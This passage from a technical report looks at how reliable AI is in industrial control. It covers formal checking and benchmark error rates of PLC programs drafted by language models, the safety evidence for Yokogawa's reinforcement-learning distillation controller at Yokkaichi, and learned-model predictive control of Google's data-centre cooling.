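    Fill := TRUE;
ELSIF DrainButton AND NOT Fill THEN
    Drain := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Suppose a language model had left out "AND NOT Fill" in the last condition. A tester who opens the fill valve, presses stop and then opens the drain valve would notice nothing wrong. A model checker lets every button take any value in every scan and searches for a sequence that breaks the property by leaving both valves open. No single scan can do so, because both valves start closed and each scan opens at most one. With two scans, the checker finds a counterexample in which the operator presses the fill button and then, without pressing stop, the drain button.

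The checker can use induction to verify the correct program, since a search through longer and longer sequences could go on forever. Both valves start closed, so the property holds at first. Suppose it holds at the start of some scan. If someone presses stop, both valves close. The fill valve opens only if the drain valve is closed, and the drain valve opens only if the fill valve is closed. In every other case nothing changes, so the property still holds at the end of the scan, and therefore after every future scan.

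*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies a more general form, k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k scans in a row. The tool proved that two motors in a start-up sequence never run together. That program was the only one tested in Structured Text, and the other 17 were ladder diagrams, including a traffic light with eight timers. Each timer can hold 32,768 values, which makes about 10³⁶ combinations. An older checker that builds up the set of reachable states did not finish within two minutes, whereas ESBMC-PLC+ took 0.19 seconds because it expresses all the values in one formula.

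A correct proof can still be worthless if the property being proved omits a necessary requirement or the checker works from an incomplete version of the program. A program that never opens either valve also satisfies the property, so the engineer has to add a requirement that each valve opens when it should. An earlier version of the Dantas tool ignored timers in certain ladder diagrams, including one for a different traffic light. In the simplified program it checked, the orange light could never come on, so the program would have passed any rule against showing orange at the wrong moment.

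Published "verified" rates need the same caution. Tu and colleagues count a program as verified if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties, so a program could pass while violating the property that protects the plant. Their checker could not decide any of the 174 properties for a set of 32 programs with timers, and they count undecided properties as failures. The test uses 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, 53 of which engineers first had to correct or clarify. Some of the original properties contradicted each other or were true of any program.

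| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code follows the language's rules and fits the project's names and types | A wrong limit, value or order of steps |
| Review by a language model | The model found no violation of the checklist | Anything the model misunderstood |
| Test run | The outputs were right for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and scans that nobody compared |
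| Model checking | No sequence of inputs can break the stated property | Any property that nobody stated |

### How often the programs are wrong

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs written by language models compile but do not work correctly. Its benchmark, CycleBench, contains 301 tasks based on existing Structured Text programs, mostly from public code collections. For each task, a model receives a written requirement and the names of the inputs and outputs. It does not see the original program, which serves as the reference. Both programs run on the same inputs in simulated time, and the new program passes only if all its outputs match the reference after every scan. Two PLC engineers reviewed the requirements.

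The researchers tested eight models with four methods: direct generation and simplified versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, another system from 2024. The simplified versions kept the compiler loop but left out formal verification. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled behaved incorrectly.

The last column of the next table shows CycleGen, the researchers' own method. It generates five candidate programs and a set of tests, allows one repair for each candidate that doesn't compile, and chooses the candidate that does best on the tests.

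| Model | Compiled, direct | Correct, direct | Correct with CycleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 73.8% |
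| All eight | 84.9% | 74.6% | 83.3% |

CycleGen helped the weaker models most, but it used more than nine times as much text per task as direct generation. Most of the gain came from having five candidates to choose from, and increasing the number to eight brought no further improvement.

Success fell steeply as programs got longer. In direct generation, 87% of programs were correct when the reference program had up to 20 lines, 80% at 21 to 40 lines, 55% at 41 to 80 lines and 49% above that. In the longest group, a third of the programs that compiled were wrong. The vessel's trip would belong to the shortest group, where the models failed about one task in eight. Half the reference programs had 29 lines or fewer, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how well the models could write the program for a whole plant.

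The researchers also sorted, by fault, 157 programs, written by five of the models, that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. The most common fault, found in 43 programs, was updating an output wrongly. Another 35 had errors in arithmetic or at a limit, and 25 had errors in timing or in the order of calls. In one program, a motion-activated light came on one scan late because the program called its timer before passing on the new sensor reading.

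### A program that is wrong only in between

One of the GPT-4o programs shows how such a fault can escape a test. The task was to program a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place along at each step. A factory might use one to track which positions on a conveyor hold a bottle. This register has four bits, Q0 to Q3, and each new value, D0, enters at Q0 and moves towards Q3. A second input sets all the bits to 1, and a third resets them to 0.

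The reference program starts at the far end of the row:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

The program that GPT-4o wrote makes the same four assignments in the opposite order, starting with Q0 := D0. Each assignment takes effect before the next line runs, so Q1 receives the new value of Q0 instead of the old one. Q2 and Q3 then receive it too, and the whole register holds the new value after a single step.

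| Scan | Event | Reference, Q0 to Q3 | GPT-4o program, Q0 to Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | No change | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

At scan 12, the conveyor would still hold three bottles, but the program's record would show none. The reset at scan 14 clears both registers and the two programs match again, so a test that checks only the final outputs would pass this program.

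Such errors are common. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures. Comparing the first, last and every fifth scan would have missed 34, or about 22%, though the number missed ranges from 19 to 44 depending on where the count starts. A wrong output that lasts one scan may be too short to move a heavy valve, but it can increment a counter or start a sequence that continues after the output is correct again.

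### Newer models and simulated plants

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside GPT-5.5. It connected each program the models wrote to a simulated plant, because a program can give its commands in the right order and still fail. For example, it may command a gripper to close, wait a fixed time and then command the lift to rise. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the part.

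With direct generation, GPT-5.5 solved 83.96% of the easy cases and 24.51% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved more than 95% of the easy cases, but none of the newer models beat GPT-5.5 on the hard ones. GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule, such as a ban on moving without an interlock, in 65% of its runs on hard tasks that involved moving machinery. A run could complete its task and still break a safety rule.

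Running GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of four generation loops, including SemaPLC, did not consistently improve its results. In the direct tests, the models had only one attempt per program. Nobody has compared the simulated plants with measurements from real equipment. Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable, the strongest public models in December 2026, so current error rates may be lower.

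### Tests that share the program's mistake

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests are not an independent check because both depend on the same reading of the requirement. In PLCWorld, one Agents4PLC program had to hand a part to a receiver. The program waited for confirmation that the receiver had the part before releasing it, but the receiver could not confirm until the program released the part. The properties that Agents4PLC generated for verification reflected the same misreading, so the program passed verification and then waited forever.

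CycleGen writes its tests before any program exists, which prevents the model from fitting the tests to its code. However, the tests are often wrong. When Chen and colleagues ran 138 of these test sets on the correct reference programs, the programs passed every test in only 75 sets. A plant would have the same problem if a model drafted a vessel's trip and wrote its tests from the same misread limit, which would be a common cause failure introduced during design.

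Real plant data can provide a more independent test, but only for situations that have occurred. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked the model Claude to write programs that behaved like 47 hidden PLC programs, using recordings of the hidden programs' inputs and outputs. After at most three rounds of feedback, 43 matched their recordings exactly. The researchers then tried inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault. Only 12 programs were still exactly right, and a pulse generator that had matched its recording exactly agreed with the original program on 13% of scans.

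The missing evidence was the main cause. When the researchers added a recording of rare behaviour for 31 of the programs, average agreement on new inputs of that kind rose from 80% to 98%. Years of normal records from the vessel would not include a pressure of 14 bar, so a program without a trip could match them perfectly.

### How IEC 61508 grades engineering tools

IEC 61508 has rules for the software that engineers use to build a safety program. It divides these tools into three classes according to what an error in the tool could do:

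- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly, as the certification company UL (2024) explains. A text editor is one example.
- T2 tools test or verify the program. An error in one can hide a mistake but cannot put one into the code.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code. Compilers belong here.

A language model fits T3 if it drafts the trip program and T2 if it writes only test cases. For a T3 tool, the standard calls for documentation of how the tool behaves, an assessment of how it could fail, and evidence that it behaves as documented. That evidence can come from validation tests or a history of successful use, and it applies to a particular version of the tool.

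Language models meet these demands poorly. No document specifies which program a model will write for a given requirement, so an assessor has nothing to compare its output with. The version is also uncertain, because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues note that the model names they used do not identify fixed versions. A company can avoid this problem by running a model on its own computers, as Midea does with two DeepSeek models, but the model still has no specification. A record of getting one short program in eight wrong would also disqualify any compiler.

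It is more practical to place no trust in the model and to check its draft as if an unknown programmer had written it. The standard allows this. Where evidence about a T3 tool is missing, other measures must control the faults it may introduce. The draft is ordinary code, so methods that are poorly suited to neural networks work well on it. A reviewer can trace each requirement to a line, a tester can run every branch, and a model checker can prove the main properties. The safety case then depends on the compiler and the checking tools, whose behaviour, unlike the model's, is specified. But the review may take up much of the time the model saved.

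A draft of the trip program is at usage level B1 rather than B2 in TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), because the finished trip closes the valve without human approval. A draft for the vessel's ordinary pressure loop is outside the safety function, and level C is the closest fit because poor pressure control would make the trip act more often.

### From chat to a running machine

Kersting and Benndorf, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built an assistant that can take a program all the way to the controller. It has access to the plant's list of signals, its variable names and its existing programs. The engineer extends its reach in four steps:

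1. Advice: the assistant answers questions in text and uses no tools.
2. Code: it displays a program when the engineer asks for one.
3. Compilation: the engineer starts the compiler, and the assistant receives any error messages.
4. Deployment: the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. When the engineer asked whether blue discs were available, the assistant said no, because the plant data contained no magazine or sensor for them. It then wrote a program for a sequence of five discs, which the engineer compiled and deployed. For this, the researchers had to supplement the signal list by explaining where the magazines stood and which way the belt moved.

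The steps prevent the assistant from changing a running machine unasked, but nothing between compilation and deployment tests what the program does. In CycleBench, a seventh of the programs that compiled were wrong. An engineer has to find such errors by reading the code before approving deployment. That may be acceptable for a disc sorter, but a hazardous plant would also need test runs and model checking before deployment. Kersting and Benndorf recognise that a program that compiles may not work correctly, and they have not yet evaluated the assistant quantitatively.

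The large suppliers already sell similar assistants. Kersting and Benndorf list products from Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R. The oldest of these, Beckhoff's TwinCAT Chat, dates from April 2023. In their comparison, the Siemens Engineering Copilot can write, compile and deploy code from a chat but does not use the plant's own data. They found that these products lack controlled evaluation data.

Spec2Control is a research system that draws function block diagrams for ABB controllers. According to Kersting and Benndorf, it made 98.6% of the connections correctly in 65 test cases and reduced engineering effort by 94 to 96%. SemaPLC had an average output score of 52.2 on tasks based on the same ten plant descriptions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the systems use different notations and a diagram with every connection correct can still contain a wrong limit.

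The only measured result from everyday engineering comes from KUKA, which has built SemaPLC into its programming software. Tu and colleagues say that a typical custom project needs about one person-month of PLC programming and debugging, and that internal project reports show an average saving of 45%. They do not explain how the saving was measured, or whether the programs had more or fewer faults than before. They also quote an engineer whose team finished an urgent job in one day instead of working overtime, though the team had not yet run the program on the customer's site when the engineer was quoted.

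## A reinforcement-learning controller on a chemical distillation column

In January 2022 a learned controller took over two valves at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant then belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, built the controller using FKDPP, an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Citing a market survey, Yokogawa (2023) describes the controller as the first of its kind that any plant has formally adopted for direct control. Conventional equipment still protects the distillation column, so the open questions are how often the controller could push the column towards danger and what evidence could establish that frequency.

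### A job for operators

The two valves belong to a distillation column that purifies butadiene, the flammable raw material for the rubber. Liquid boils at the bottom of the column, and the vapour rises through liquid trickling down, becoming richer in whatever boils most easily. Butadiene and its impurities boil at nearly the same temperature, so separating them requires steady conditions. The plant has to keep the liquid level near its target while heating the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible.

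Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day, according to a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. Most of the plant already ran automatically, and Sakura's team looked for a task that conventional control had not solved.

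A PID loop adjusts one valve to control one measurement. On this column, the two valves must together control the level and the heat supply, and rain or snow can suddenly upset the balance. Many plants handle such problems with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict the process and adjusts the targets of several PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) argues that this method works poorly when there is rapid vaporisation or when raw materials or machinery change. Yokogawa has a commercial interest in this claim, but the plant's staff confirm in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried both PID control and advanced process control on these valves without success.

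### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The state is the information the controller has at a given moment. For this column, *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) lists data such as the feed rate, the temperature and the amount of product. In an interview for Purdum's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa adds the outdoor temperature. The action is a new opening for each valve. The reward is a score that a formula assigns after each action, for example higher for saving steam and lower for letting the level drift. The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible.

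An action can look good at first and cause trouble later, so the algorithm adds up future rewards, giving less weight to distant ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Let γ be 0.9. Suppose that opening the waste heat valve fully earns 2 points now but disturbs the level, which costs 5 points at the next step. The total is 2 − 0.9 × 5, or −2.5. A smaller opening that earns 1 point at each step totals 1.9, so it is the better choice. Nobody gives the algorithm these totals. It estimates the total Q for taking action a in state s from the reward it receives and its own estimate for the state that follows, s′:

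Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state. With enough trials the estimates settle, and the policy favours the action with the highest estimate.

Learned components usually lack a written specification. The reward formula partly serves as one, since an engineer can read it and object to it. But it specifies only what the controller should aim for, and a mistake in it is a systematic failure. If the formula rewards low steam use and leaves out purity, training will produce a controller that sacrifices purity. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, considers reward design the key to the method.

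Gopalakrishnan says that the controller has boundaries and receives a penalty that grows as it moves away from the desired result. A penalty discourages an action but does not prevent it. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), an academic review, stresses that such controllers need built-in safety constraints.

### What FKDPP does differently

FKDPP stands for Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, and each part of the name refers to a way of learning from fewer trials. Dynamic policy programming changes the policy only slightly at each update, so a few misleading trials cannot ruin the policy. The kernel method estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from the values of similar ones. For example, if the algorithm has learned what to do at levels of 50% and 54%, it can reasonably estimate what to do at 52%.

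The factorial part reduces the number of options to evaluate. Ten valves with five settings each allow almost ten million combinations, but considering each valve separately leaves only 50 settings. For the two valves at Yokkaichi, the reduction is only from 25 combinations to 10 settings, so this feature matters more for larger systems.

Researchers at Nara used an earlier version of the method to train robots with many joints. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP on a simulated chemical plant. The algorithm increased the plant's output and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller, although it started without a model of the plant. Results can depend heavily on settings that engineers choose before training. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement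 learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) modified the approach so that, in simulation, the policy keeps improving even with poor settings.

According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, FKDPP needs about 30 learning trials. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that other reinforcement learning methods, by contrast, need too many trials to be practical where every trial carries a risk. This argument is weaker at Yokkaichi, because the early trials took place in a simulator.

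Donepudi and colleagues also compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning". If the installed controller did learn constantly, it would conflict with ISO/IEC TR 5469, which allows learning during operation only at usage level D. The Yokkaichi controller is at level C because it can change how often the protection has to act. But one trained version has replaced another there, which suggests that the policy stays fixed between versions. A fixed policy also takes little computation to run. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, notes that most of the computation happens during training.

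### From the simulator to the plant

The project started in August 2020 with a safety technology subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa had already tried FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks, where it had to control the level in the lowest tank despite random disturbances. For the column, the algorithm learned its policy in a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information.

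They then compared the policy with a year of past plant data to see whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it again.

Past data only cover how the column responded to what operators did. If an operator opened a valve to 40% when the policy would have chosen 60%, the data don't include the column's response to 60%, and the engineers have to rely on the simulator again.

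For the next six months the controller only gave recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed the values they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and screens that runs the plant. This exposed the policy to the real column, but its recommendations reached the valves only if operators accepted them. The share of recommendations they rejected would be valuable safety evidence, but neither Control Global nor the company releases report it.

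The controller moved the valves itself only after this. Fixed rules limited its output, and the plant kept its alarms, emergency shutoff, fire protection and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators could stop the controller at any time and return to the ordinary DCS. Rule-based limits are simpler than a safety filter, which predicts where a proposed action would lead. If the rules limit each valve separately, both valves can stay within their limits while the level drifts out of range.

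Yokogawa also checked the controller against Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants, according to its vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023). The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* links such checks to conventional hazard studies, in which a team examines what could go wrong in each part of a plant.

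The published summary for the JSR column offers limited reassurance. It says the output must stay within safe operating specifications and the accuracy must stay above "a certain level", but it doesn't give the level. For another plant controller, from ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, the Liaison Council lists a warning when the plant leaves the range covered in training, but it lists no such warning for the JSR column. The summary dates from March 2021 and describes a system whose recommendations a human accepts or rejects. Direct control began ten months later. A Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager who worked on the project had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

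### Results at Yokkaichi

The field test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, no operator took over and all the product met its specification. But operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The run continued, so the lack of manual takeovers partly reflects the operators' decision not to act on their doubts.

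After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In March 2023, the companies agreed to use it permanently. Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had worked for more than four years without problems related to the model.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Steam use | About 40% lower than with manual control |
| Product | All within specification |
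| Liquid level | Within 5% of the target |
| Operators | No routine valve adjustments, only monitoring |

The 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the plant's total consumption. Yokogawa gives the same figure for the corresponding carbon dioxide emissions. In the release, Yokogawa does not say how long the comparison period was or how it allowed for differences in weather and raw materials. The comparison is with manual control, so it doesn't show that FKDPP would outperform a newly designed conventional controller.

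Yokogawa counts the lighter workload as a safety benefit, because people who make fewer manual entries make fewer mistakes. That is plausible for a task that came up every 15 minutes, day and night, but the company gives no count of errors, alarms or emergency shutdowns before and after the change.

### What 840 hours can show

Suppose the controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that would lead to harm if no protection acted. The chance of no such failure in T hours is e^(−λT). At 95% confidence, the highest rate that is still compatible with a failure-free run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

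e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

For 840 hours the limit is about 0.0036 per hour, or one dangerous failure every 12 days. The controller's actual failure rate is very probably much lower, but the field test was too short to demonstrate that. The lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets a plant operator assume for an ordinary control system is 0.00001 per hour. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

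Four years of continuous operation is about 35,000 hours. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, the limit falls to about 0.00009 per hour, still almost nine times too high. This result assumes that "no model-related problems" means no dangerous failures, and that the same version ran throughout.

The assumption of a constant rate is also questionable, because systematic failures depend on conditions rather than on time. A controller with a fault that appears only in hot weather would pass any number of tests in January and February. The year with a 40°C temperature range is therefore better evidence than the same number of hours in steady conditions would be. Ten plants could collect 300,000 hours in less than four years, but only if they all ran the same controller on the same process, and each FKDPP controller learns on a model of its own plant.

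### Other ways to make the case

Engineers don't need to prove that the controller has a low failure rate if it can do little harm. They can work out the worst that could happen if the two valves were moved to any positions in any order, then check that the column stays within its design limits or that the protection acts in time. This argument would hold even for a controller that moved the valves at random, so it doesn't depend on the training.

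The plant could also assume a high failure rate and install better protection. The limit from four failure-free years is 0.75 dangerous failures a year. If the pressure vessel's relief valve fails once in 100 demands and the target is 10 ruptures in a million years, the trip would need a PFD of 0.0013, near the strict end of SIL 2. The limit from 840 hours is 31 failures a year, so the trip would need a PFD of 0.00003, which is in the SIL 4 band that designers of process plants try to avoid.

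Minor events provide evidence much faster. Suppose an alarm for high liquid level used to sound once a week. If nothing had changed, the chance of 35 days without an alarm would be less than 1%, so a test as short as the one at Yokkaichi could show an improvement. The plant could also count operator takeovers and the times the controller reached its output limits. It would still have to justify using minor events as evidence about dangerous ones, because a controller might cause fewer small deviations but more large ones.

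Simulation can supply the missing hours and, more usefully, the missing faults. Engineers can freeze the level sensor, jam a valve or cut off the waste heat thousands of times without risk. They should run these tests in a different simulator from the one used in training. If the training simulator misrepresents how the column boils, the policy has learned the same error, and testing there will not reveal it.

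### More demands on the same trip

If a learned controller triples the demands on the pressure vessel's trip, from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the risk of rupture rises from 4.4 to 13 in a million per year. The vessel then misses its target of 10 in a million, although no safety device has changed. To meet the target, demands must average no more than about one every 4.4 years. Alternatively, the owner could test the trip every nine months instead of every year, which would lower the trip's PFD to 0.0033 and meet the target even with the extra demands.

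But the owner may not notice that anything has changed. At 0.3 demands a year, there is a 30% chance of seeing none in four years. The owner would need ten years without a demand to rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD works only when demands are rare, and IEC draws the line at one a year. Each hidden fault in the trip can cause at most one rupture, because the fault is then no longer hidden. However many demands there are, the trip therefore cannot let through more of them than it develops faults. If demands arrive at a rate D, faults at a rate λ, and technicians test the trip at intervals of T, the rate at which a demand meets a failed trip is approximately

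λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

This reduces to the familiar D × λT/2 when DT is small and approaches λ when DT is large. The next table shows the results of both methods for the vessel, with yearly tests and the relief valve included.

| Demands per year | Ruptures per million years, simple multiplication | Ruptures per million years, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 12 |
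| 1 | 44 | 32 |
| 5 | 219 | 70 |
| 12 | 526 | 80 |

At 0.3 demands a year, the vessel misses its risk target by either method of calculation. With monthly demands, simple multiplication overstates the risk more than sixfold, but the true risk is still eight times the target.

When demands come more than once a year, the trip's rate of one dangerous failure per million hours puts it in the SIL 1 band, although the same hardware met the SIL 2 figure when demands were rare. More frequent proof tests no longer help much, because a demand is likely to reveal a fault before a test does. With monthly demands, testing twice a year instead of once lowers the result only from 80 to 73.

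A learned controller can raise or lower the demand rate. A steadier liquid level should mean fewer demands. But a reward for saving energy favors running with smaller margins, which leaves less time to recover when the weather changes or a sensor fails. Comparing the plant's records of alarms and trips before and after January 2022 would show which effect is stronger at Yokkaichi.

### Retraining as a change to the plant

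Management of change is the formal review that a plant completes before it alters equipment, software or procedures. Retraining a controller should go through this review because it can change the controller's response in any state, including those in which the previous version passed its tests. Retuning a PID loop, by contrast, changes three numbers whose effects are well understood.

The companies' accounts of what happened after the 2022 maintenance shutdown differ. Yokogawa's March 2023 release says that the same model could remain in use despite modifications to the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues say that it needed no retraining. Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version, modified using data from the first, started in April 2022. All three accounts can be true if the old version still worked and the companies replaced it anyway. In that case, the 840 hours are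 evidence about the first version only, and the year that followed is evidence about its successor.

A change to the plant still calls for a review, even if the model stays the same. If technicians replace a heat exchanger, the same valve opening may deliver more heat than it did in the simulator. TR 5469 describes this as concept drift.

When Yokogawa interviewed the Yokkaichi team, its members were working on a new version meant to hold the level within 2% of the target instead of 5%. They said they could return to the current model if the new one failed, but going back helps only if someone notices the failure in time. A review of the new version should therefore cover the simulator and the reward formula as well as the finished policy. It should repeat every earlier test, including the period in which operators enter the values, and update the demand rate in the hazard assessment. The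 count of failure-free hours would restart from zero.

Such discipline will be harder to maintain as retraining becomes easier. Yokogawa (2023) introduced FKDPP for small controllers that people without AI expertise can train and install, with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. Tanoguchi says the customer is responsible for ensuring safety in these simpler applications. Plants already change ordinary control loops without formal review, and they could easily do the same with a retrained model.

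### Later installations

Yokogawa tested the small version on an experimental furnace. The temperature settled in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 under an automatically tuned PID loop. Gopalakrishnan says FKDPP shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240 in a trial at a Japanese craft brewery. Neither result is evidence about failures. A short training phase also doesn't necessarily make the whole project faster. Gopalakrishnan says a typical project takes one to two years, mostly because of validation, while Donepudi and colleagues give seven to eight months for conventional advanced process control, which they call lengthy.

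The largest installation so far, which Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025, is at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Several FKDPP controllers there run a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such units, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then drives the gases out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a control failure could have worse consequences than one that only made butadiene impure.

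Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

The release calls the controllers "agents" in the reinforcement-learning sense of whatever carries out the policy; they are not built on language models. Yokogawa describes them as coordinated, whereas Gopalakrishnan describes several agents working independently. The difference matters for the hazard analysis because controllers that are stable individually can still amplify each other's corrections. If they all trained on the same simulator, an error in it could also push them all in the wrong direction at once.

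Much of the published evidence on FKDPP comes from Yokogawa and its customers. The trade magazine Chemical Processing gave the algorithm a Vaaler Award in 2025. Experienced engineers judge the entries on their significance for plant operations, their novelty and how widely the industry could use them, so the award is not a safety assessment.

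## Predictive control with learned models: Google's cooling plants

The controller at Yokkaichi learned which valve openings to choose. Another approach is to learn how the plant responds and use that to calculate the best action at every step. Google has used this approach to cool data centres since 2016. Overheated servers are a smaller hazard than leaking butadiene, but the safeguards that Google and its partners describe would also apply in a chemical plant.

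### Plan several steps, carry out one

Many refineries and chemical plants already use model predictive control, the main form of advanced process control. The controller predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of inputs over the next few steps. It chooses the cheapest sequence that keeps the plant within its limits, applies only the first input, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. In symbols, it chooses the inputs u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that minimise

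ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁)

subject to these conditions for every step i from 0 to n − 1:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with uᵢ in U and xᵢ₊₁ in X

- x is the state of the plant, such as its temperatures and pressures, and x₀ is the state measured now.
- u is the set of inputs, such as fan speeds and valve openings.
- f is the model, which predicts the next state from the current state and inputs.
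- ℓ is the cost of one step, for example the electricity used.
- U and X are the inputs and states that the engineers allow.
- n is the number of steps the controller looks ahead.

Applying only the first input limits the damage from a poor model. If the room turns out warmer than predicted, the next calculation starts from its actual temperature.

In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues tested this method on a Google server floor (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*). Dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve to control, cool the floor by blowing air over pipes of cold water. Every 30 seconds, the controller optimised about 1,200 variables to keep temperatures and air pressures close to their targets while limiting the use of fans and water. It also had to keep each setting, and the change in that setting at each step, within fixed limits. The method could save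 about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the existing PID loops. That estimate rests on tests of about a day each, and the PID loops were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

### When the model comes from data

Engineers traditionally build f from physics, such as the balance of heat flowing in and out. A learned model takes less work, but it needs data that show how the inputs affect the plant, and a well-controlled plant produces little of that data.

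Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of records from the PID loops and another on three hours in which the computer varied the fans and valves at random within safe ranges. Under comparable conditions, control with the three-hour model cost 6.5% less than control with the other. The PID loops had kept a fixed difference between the temperature of the incoming water and that of the air leaving each handler, so a model can learn this difference from the records without learning how the valve affects the air temperature.

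*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) found the same problem using 131 days of measurements from a Trondheim house with a heat pump. The researchers used two models to forecast the indoor temperature if the heating water were 6°C warmer or cooler. When the models received only a short stretch of past data, the forecasts hardly changed. Such a model can forecast an ordinary day well but is useless for deciding how much to heat the house.

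An optimiser makes the problem worse because it looks for the action with the best predicted result, so it can choose a poor action that the model overrates. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) demonstrated this in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, where they used two models of a simulated vinyl acetate plant to find its most profitable steady operating point. One model combined known physics with neural networks for the reaction rates, and the other was purely a neural network. Both reproduced the plant's measurements accurately, but the plant had one best operating point and the models produced many false ones. In the worst cases, following the combined model lost close to 30% of the profit, and following the pure network lost more than 50%.

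Low prediction error is weak evidence for a safety case. A more relevant test is to change one of the model's inputs and check whether the prediction changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's first system advised operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

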